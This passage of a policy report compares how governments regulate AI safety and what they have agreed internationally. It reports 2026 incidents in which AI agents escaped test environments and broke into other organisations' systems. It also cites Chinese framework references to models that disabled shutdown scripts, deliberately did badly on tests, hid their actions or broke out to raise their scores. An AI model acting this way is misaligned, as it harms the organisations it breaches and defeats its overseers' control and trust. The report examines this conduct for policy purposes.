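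A lower threshold would bring the 400-billion-parameter model under California's law, but it might only postpone the problem. If developers keep getting more ability from each operation, capable models will eventually fall below 10<sup>25</sup> too. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside companies. The European Commission can already designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, which partly addresses the problem, but California has no such power under its current law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats which companies the law should cover as one of the state's main choices.

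### The agents that left their tests

From July 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The main incidents were:

- *OpenAI, May.* Agents used RubyGems, an online platform for programmers, to reach the internet. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI confirmed its involvement only in September. It described the agents' tasks as harmless.
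- *OpenAI, July.* Hundreds of agents left an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face.
- *Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July.* Claude models entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.
- *Google, disclosed on 18 September.* A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. It had treated them as part of the exercise, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

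Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot have had similar incidents.

**The EU** had the most direct powers. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies briefed the Commission before they went public about the hacks. But a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not file a formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

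The European Commission says that on 9 October it called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped control. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

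**The UK** responded mainly by proposing new powers in its amendment to the cyber bill. Existing law does not fit these incidents well. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime only if someone intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. A developer whose agent escapes by accident probably does neither. If the agent took personal data, the ICO could investigate whether the organisations involved had protected it properly. However, nobody has a general duty to tell the government that a model has escaped.

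**The United States** had no federal AI safety law to enforce, so the White House obtained the Accord and its task force demanded incident reports. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has stronger powers because companies must respond to its subpoenas for documents, while responding to a request under the June order is voluntary.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could have a case if, for example, a company misled customers about its safeguards. This would regulate testing only indirectly, because an escaped agent harms the organisation whose systems it enters, and that organisation may not be a customer. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order requiring changes and seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

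*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its frontier model law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, while McCandlish blames the compute threshold. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

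All three changes might be needed. Lowering the compute threshold would not help if a law counted only incidents that injured someone, and a broader definition of an incident would still leave out models below the threshold. California instead relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI in November. A group of Republican attorneys general has also been examining the Hugging Face incident, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, so interest in the case is not limited to Democratic states.

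### Does EU law reach a model under test?

The Commission's case may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model its developer has not yet released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, but not "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a deliberate trial of a system outside a laboratory. An unplanned escape does not clearly fit that definition.

The Commission has given different accounts of when the Act applies. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. An official quoted by Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, more cautiously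 said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. The official believed this had happened with Hugging Face.

Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act. They argue that current rules leave Europeans unprotected during research, testing and development. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, which depends on a company placing something on the market.

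Officials could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. This argument avoids part of the problem and has some support in the Act, because the duty to assess systemic risks includes those from a model's development. It is strongest if the escaped agents ran on a model already available in the EU. If the model was entirely new, the company could still reply that the duty had not begun.

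The duties for these models already applied when the May and July incidents happened, but the companies could also object that the Commission could not yet enforce them. A case about the companies' current safeguards would avoid that objection.

Incident reporting has the same difficulty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident but might not require one for future incidents. If the law covers an escape only after it has affected the EU market, regulators may not hear about near misses that could help them prevent the next escape.

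Even if the Act applies, withdrawing a model does little if it was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators specify what companies must do to prevent further incidents, which would be more useful than a recall and could include cutting models off from the internet until the company has fixed its safety problems.

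Politics may also limit what the Commission does. An EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology.

### The three approaches compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. American states have their own column because their laws are so different from federal policy.

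| | US federal government | US states | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stressed | Cyberattacks and other threats to national security | Catastrophic risks from frontier models; in some states, unfair decisions about people | Security risks from advanced models; sector regulators handle most other harms | Threats to health, safety and rights, and large-scale risks from the most capable models |
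| Legal force | Voluntary for frontier models; older discrimination and consumer laws are binding | Binding, but only in some states | AI principles are voluntary; equality and data protection laws are binding | Binding, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Who tests | CAISI and other agencies, with the developer's consent | Developers; independent auditors check hiring tools in New York City | AISI, with the developer's consent | Developers; the AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models |
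| Who can stop a system | Nobody under the June order; export controls can restrict access to a model | A court, if the attorney general sues under older laws | Nobody has a general power; the ICO can stop unlawful use of personal data | The Commission for general-purpose models; national authorities for most AI systems |
| Maximum penalty | None for refusing a voluntary request | $1 million per violation of California's frontier law; $20,000 under Colorado's law | None specific to AI; £17.5 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches; €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices |

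## How do China, Japan, South Korea, Canada and others approach AI safety?

China and South Korea have binding national rules for AI developers, while Japan's AI law imposes no fines. Canada, India, Singapore and Australia have relied mostly on voluntary guidance, and Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that resembles the EU's AI Act. China's rules are the strictest, and unusually, they require a company to go to the regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public.

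### China's rules for generative AI

China has no general AI law. Its regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology or use, building on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. It lets regulators act quickly, but it can leave gaps when a new use of AI appears before there is a rule for it, as the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* points out. AI first entered national law in January 2026, through an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that supports AI research and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment.

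The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government departments issued in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. According to the English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider must:

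- uphold "Core Socialist Values" and not generate prohibited content, such as material that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or spreads false information
- train its models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information unless another law allows its use
- take steps to prevent discrimination, including by race, sex, age and health
- stop illegal output when it finds any, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities
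- explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors

The measures also call for transparency and accuracy, so some of their vocabulary matches the OECD's. But they treat the provider as the producer of the content, which makes a company responsible for what its chatbot writes. Most penalties come from other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious. They can also take technical action against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

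In China, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. That description is broad enough to fit most public chatbots. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and features that run on a model already on file had completed a simpler registration with local regulators. An app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing number.

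In practice, this filing works much like a licence, although China does not call it one. Local regulators have taken action against unfiled services, according to the University of Turku, so a company cannot safely launch a service without filing, whereas it normally could in the EU.

In China, a national standard that took effect in November 2025 gives companies and officials a way to judge generative AI services. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) lists 31 types of risk and requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers contain none of them. The company must also sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or designed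 to draw out illegal content, but it must answer all others, so a company can't comply by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, which probably made it more practical. But the American researchers who translated it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

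### Labels on AI-generated content

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, 11 months before the EU's transparency duties. CADE's *China enforces new AI content identification rules starting today* describes the two kinds of label they require. People can see or hear explicit labels, such as watermarks or spoken notices. Implicit labels are hidden in the file, for example in its metadata, where software can read them.

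The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require the explicit label to stay with content that leaves the service. If a user downloads or copies a picture, for example, the provider must make sure that the file carries the label. A mandatory national standard specifies the format, and app stores must verify compliance when they review an app (law firm Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*).

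Other narrow rules followed in 2026. In April, ten departments issued a trial guideline under which organisations working on AI are to set up ethics committees and some high-risk projects go to a panel of experts. Zhao reports in *China's new AI rules* that by July China had also issued rules on AI companions and other human-like services. The December 2025 draft of those rules covered emotional manipulation and child protection.

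### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China has addressed the danger of a model escaping its developer's control mainly in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published in three versions under the CAC's guidance. The generative AI and labelling measures do not cover this danger.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. The framework did not rule out future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

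The second version, a year later, added a category for AI's wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that a system's level depends on what it is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A customer-service chatbot and a system that controls a power grid could therefore need different safeguards even if they run on the same model.

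Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, drew attention to how the second version treats catastrophic risks. The second version warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. Sheehan and Singer were less impressed by its response to the risks of open models, which was only to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to those built on it.

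TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, treats loss of control as a less distant possibility. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did badly on a test or hid what they had done. It also refers to models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads.

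The third version also has a long appendix on AI agents. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares the appendix's method to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials when the agent is taken out of service.

The framework includes some safety risks that an American list would not, such as foreign export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software. It also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", so Chinese officials do not intend the framework as a reason to slow AI development.

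Sheehan and Singer compare China's framework to NIST's because both are advice that could shape later rules. They expect China to turn its advice into binding standards much faster, and some evidence already supports this. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after the framework's first version, and a mandatory labeling standard was in force within a year.

### Political content and loss of control

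Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published a list of six AI risks. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that he also put political security first, citing deepfakes and mass-produced rumours, and cyberattacks second, with Anthropic's Mythos as an example. None of his six headings was a model escaping human control.

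But other senior officials take that danger seriously. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that leave their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

This concern has begun to appear in more practical documents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other departments issued a policy on AI agents. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, published by Geopolitechs, contrasts it with years of rules focused mainly on generative AI, filings, content and data. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an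 agent's decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. According to Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, it would be the first of its kind in the world.

Until that standard is in force, China regulates what chatbots may say much more firmly than what agents may do. The 2023 measures do not apply to companies that develop AI without offering it to the public. They might therefore not cover an agent that escaped during a private test in Shanghai, although China's general cybersecurity laws could still apply. The EU's AI Act might not cover such an agent either.

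Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which creates another difficulty. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that open models' safeguards are easier to remove, and China's filing system does not cover copies that people run abroad. However, these models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents, because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

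### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, partly because of public concern about deepfakes, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) reports that police recorded 3,411 cyber sex crimes in the year to October 2025, about 1,200 of which involved deepfakes.

The act supports the AI industry with research funding, data centres and training, and it regulates three subjects:

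- *Generative AI.* Providers must clearly label images, video and audio that people could mistake for real. For other content, a hidden label is enough. The duty falls on companies that provide AI services, not on their users.
- *High-impact AI.* Companies must tell people in advance that they use AI in areas such as health care, transport and lending, arrange human oversight and have a plan to protect users.
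- *High-performance AI.* Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Whether a model is covered depends partly on a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as California's.

A foreign company must also appoint a representative in South Korea if it has worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million), Korean revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily users there. OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

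The act has changed little for most developers so far. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that when the act took effect, the government knew of no model anywhere that met the criteria for high-performance AI. It also knew of no Korean service in the high-impact category, because it counted only systems that make decisions without a person. A hiring tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter could therefore avoid the strictest duties, though the EU will treat the same tool as high-risk.

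For at least the first year, the government will not investigate or punish companies, and a support desk advises them instead. Fines could start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, but the government may extend the grace period. After that, a company will pay a fine only if it ignores an order to correct a problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly the same as Colorado's limit for a single violation and far below the EU's €15 million.

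South Korean officials called the country's safety duties for frontier models a world first, which is doubtful because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's law since 1 January 2026. South Korea has a better claim to be the first country with a comprehensive AI law in force, because the EU is not a country and much of its Act did not yet apply.

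Some critics thought South Korea had moved too soon. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey in which 98% of 101 local AI startups had no system for complying. Mok also feared delays, because the science ministry can take up to 60 days to confirm whether a product counts as high-impact. That problem seems to have been small so far, as companies had asked for only about ten confirmations by September, according to OhmyNews. The low number could also mean that many companies still do not know whether the law applies to them. The ministry is revising its guidelines on the subject and aims to finish in January 2027.

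### Japan's law without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, is mainly meant to encourage AI. It created a headquarters led by the prime minister and attended by the whole cabinet, and it requires a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

The act requires companies to cooperate with the government's AI measures. The government can investigate uses of AI that infringe people's rights, and can then give the company guidance or advice. But the act contains no fines and no power to order a product off the market. It mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as dangers, and leaves their punishment to existing laws. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business describe good practice.

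Government advice may work better in Japan than elsewhere, because large Japanese companies often follow it to protect their reputation and their relationship with ministries. Foreign developers have less reason to do so. If one refused, the government would have to rely on another law, such as the data protection law.

### Canada after its failed bill

Canada nearly passed one of the first general AI laws. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The Act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased output. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

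Critics objected that the bill left its most important term, "high-impact", for ministers to define later. They also opposed letting the department that promotes the AI industry oversee it. The government proposed extensive amendments in 2023, but the bill lapsed in committee when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

In September 2023, while MPs were still debating the bill, Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. Signatories promise to assess risks, test their systems, label AI-generated content where they can and keep people in charge of monitoring, but nobody can fine them for breaking the code. It was meant to apply until the law took effect, and it remains in place even though the bill failed.

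No single measure has replaced the bill. The government opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 to study advanced models, and in 2025 it appointed its first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who emphasised adopting AI more and regulating it less. He preferred updating privacy law to reviving the bill. Canada's strictest rules are narrower. A directive requires federal departments to assess the impact of software that helps make decisions about people, and in Quebec an organisation must tell people when it has made a decision about them entirely by machine. Neither rule requires developers to test frontier models.

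### India, Singapore, Australia and Brazil

India combines general advice with a strict rule on deepfakes. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 propose no new AI law, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". But in February 2026 the government changed its binding rules for online platforms, which must now make sure that realistic AI-generated content carries a label and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The short deadline may protect victims of deepfakes, but it gives platforms little time to question an order that is wrong or politically motivated.

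Singapore concentrates on practical testing tools. In 2022 it released AI Verify, software that companies can use to check their systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. In January 2026 it published one of the first government frameworks for AI agents, which advises companies to limit what an agent can do and to decide in advance when a person must approve its actions. Both are voluntary. Singapore legislates when it sees a specific danger. For example, since 2024 it has banned deepfakes of candidates during elections.

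In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it dropped the idea of a separate law and chose to rely on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI safety institute. Like the UK, Australia now depends on sector regulators for most uses of AI, and its institute cannot require developers to hand over models.

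Brazil's bill gives more attention to individual rights than any of the other seven countries' measures. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 would let people ask for an explanation of a high-risk AI system's decision, contest it and have a person review it. It would ban some uses and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover. It would also make developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which the EU's Act does not. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

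### How the countries compare

| Country | Main instrument | Legal force | Harm stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Measures on generative AI and labelling | Binding | Prohibited content; increasingly, loss of control |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Binding, but no fines before January 2027 | Deepfakes and automated decisions in sensitive areas |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Statutory, without penalties | Crime, data leaks and copyright infringement |
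| Canada | Code on generative AI | Voluntary | Unsafe or biased systems |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary, alongside binding rules for platforms | Deepfakes and other unlawful content |
| Singapore | Model frameworks and testing tools | Voluntary | Unreliable systems and poorly supervised agents |
| Australia | National AI Plan and guidance | Voluntary | Harms that existing laws already cover |
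| Brazil | Senate bill of 2024 | Binding if enacted | Discrimination and unfair decisions |

People often classify AI regulation by political outlook. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, cited by the University of Turku, calls the American approach market-driven, the European one rights-oriented and the Chinese one state-led. Brazil's bill fits the European type fairly well, and Australia has moved towards the American one. South Korea is harder to place because its act both promotes and regulates the industry.

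Sorting the countries by legal force has problems too. South Korea's act is binding and Japan's has no penalties, but as of December 2026 a company would not be fined under either act for ignoring it. That may change in January 2027, when South Korea's grace period could end. The categories also hide differences within countries. China regulates content by law but has so far dealt with loss of control mostly through advice, and India is labelled "voluntary" although its approach to deepfakes is close to mandatory.

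Governments can also adopt the same measure for different reasons. China, South Korea, India and the EU all require labels on some AI-generated content. South Korea acted largely because of sexual deepfakes, whereas China's labels also help the authorities trace material in a system where political content is the first concern. A company could probably use much of the same labelling technology in all four places, even though the governments would disagree about which content is harmful.

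## What have governments agreed together, and who has declined to sign?

Since 2023 governments have issued a series of joint texts on AI, but almost none creates a legal obligation. The only treaty among them has broad exceptions and had not entered into force by the end of 2025. The nonbinding declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park and New Delhi are the only main texts that the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and China have all supported.

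| Text | US | UK | EU | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a G7 member | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Binds those that ratify it, once in force |
| Paris statement (2025) | Declined | Declined | Yes | Yes | None |
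| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (2026) | No | No | Commission president | No | None |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if someone misuses them or people lose control of them, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

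The governments promised to work on a shared scientific understanding of the risks and on safety policies in their own countries. They expected those policies to differ "based on national circumstances", so a government could keep the promise with a strict law or with voluntary guidance. They also said that developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the declaration gave developers no duties.

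Bletchley's most lasting results were scientific. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, governments commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This became the *International AI Safety Report*. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China, also backed a plan for governments to test models before release.

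The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to defining unacceptable risk. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be too great without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Their examples included a model that helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon and one that evades human oversight. China attended but did not sign.

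The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but governments have still not published a common set of thresholds. In November 2026, two and a half years after Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found gaps in Britain's own rules, the first being that they do not define acceptable risk.

Companies made more specific promises at Seoul than governments did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, from China. Four more joined later. Each promised to:

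- assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds for risks it would consider intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit

The third promise goes further than anything the companies had promised the White House in 2023. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025. California later passed a law requiring large developers to publish one, so the Seoul commitments may have mattered most as a model for legislation.

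### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India, Japan, Canada and the EU, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They wanted to widen access to the technology, avoid concentrated markets, protect workers and limit AI's energy use. They mentioned safety, but said much less about catastrophic risk than governments had at Bletchley.

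The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. The British government agreed with much of the statement but found it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. It did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

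Judging by Britain's objection, a tougher text might have won its signature, but it would probably have strengthened the American objection. The two refusals therefore aren't evidence of a common position, although many commentators suspected that Britain also wanted to avoid a disagreement with the new Trump administration.

The US and the UK did endorse the next summit's declaration, in New Delhi a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the nonbinding declaration came out a day later than expected, with the support of the United States and China. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Russia, France and the UK also endorsed it.

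Accounts differ on how many endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, partly because the official total includes organisations such as the International Fund for Agricultural Development as well as countries. India announced 88 endorsers on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 within days (The Free Press Journal, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). About 118 countries took part in the summit (The Pioneer, *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, 2026), so more than two dozen apparently did not endorse the declaration.

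The New Delhi declaration has seven themes: wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient systems. Only one is mainly about safety. A draft that the Council of the EU circulated to national delegations, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), opens with the principle of "welfare for all" and the belief that humanity should share AI's benefits. The final text also stresses respect for national sovereignty, according to *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) on Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site. The declaration's practical projects include a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and methods for making AI safer.

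New Delhi attracted about three times as many endorsers as Bletchley, but agreement on safety did not necessarily grow as much, because governments that disagree about how to control frontier models can still agree that poorer countries should have access to AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies in which the EU also takes part, started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include testing models for risks before and after release, reporting their limits publicly, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights, and helping users identify AI-generated content.

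Most of this overlaps with what American companies had promised the White House three months earlier. The main addition is a reporting scheme that the OECD opened in February 2025. Participating companies answer a standard set of questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

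Everyone answers the same questions, so outsiders can compare companies more easily than they could under the White House commitments. But the scheme relies on what companies choose to disclose. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and a company that fails to carry out one of the 11 actions faces no penalty.

Countries outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima AI Process through a "Friends Group", and some want the process to address more ordinary crimes such as fraud. In a speech the Norwegian government published as *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, Norway's representative called AI-enabled fraud an industry that the country could not fight alone. The speaker acknowledged companies' complaint that different national requirements make compliance harder for global platforms.

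### A treaty with large exceptions

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The council adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States (under President Biden), the United Kingdom, the EU, Israel and Norway were among the first to sign. Canada and Japan signed during the Paris summit. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

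A state that joins must make sure its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights. People must be able to find out when AI has significantly affected their rights, challenge the decision and complain to an authority. The state must also have a process for assessing risks, and must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

The convention has three important limits:

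- *Private companies.* A state must address the risks from companies, but may choose between applying the convention's duties to them and taking "other appropriate measures".
- *National security and defence.* States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law. It does not cover national defence at all.
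- *Research.* It generally exempts systems that are still in development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention's research exemption does not cover all research. An agent that escapes from a test and takes people's personal data could interfere with their right to privacy, so a state might have to regulate such tests. But the convention does not specify how, and it creates no international court or regulator that could fine a company.

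A country that has signed the convention is bound by it only once the country has also ratified it, which usually needs parliament's approval, and the treaty is in force. Until then, people there cannot rely on it. The treaty enters into force about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It did not yet have enough ratifications at the end of 2025. Even in force, it would change little in the EU, which plans to implement it mainly through the AI Act.

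### The United Nations and China's proposals

The UN General Assembly includes almost every country, many of them outside the G7 and the Council of Europe. In August 2025 it created two bodies on non-military AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research for governments. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* compares the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

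The United States opposed even this panel. When the UN General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and argued that governing AI was not the UN's job. That same month, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which set up no comparable UN body.

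By September the panel had issued its first thematic brief. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it and invited experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to contribute, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (*في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*). Guterres, who has repeatedly called for human control of AI, is about to step down after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical.

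China wants the UN to have the central role. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes technological barriers and exclusive blocs. In 2024 China led a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills, which passed without a vote. An American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI had passed the same way a few months earlier. In July 2025 China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

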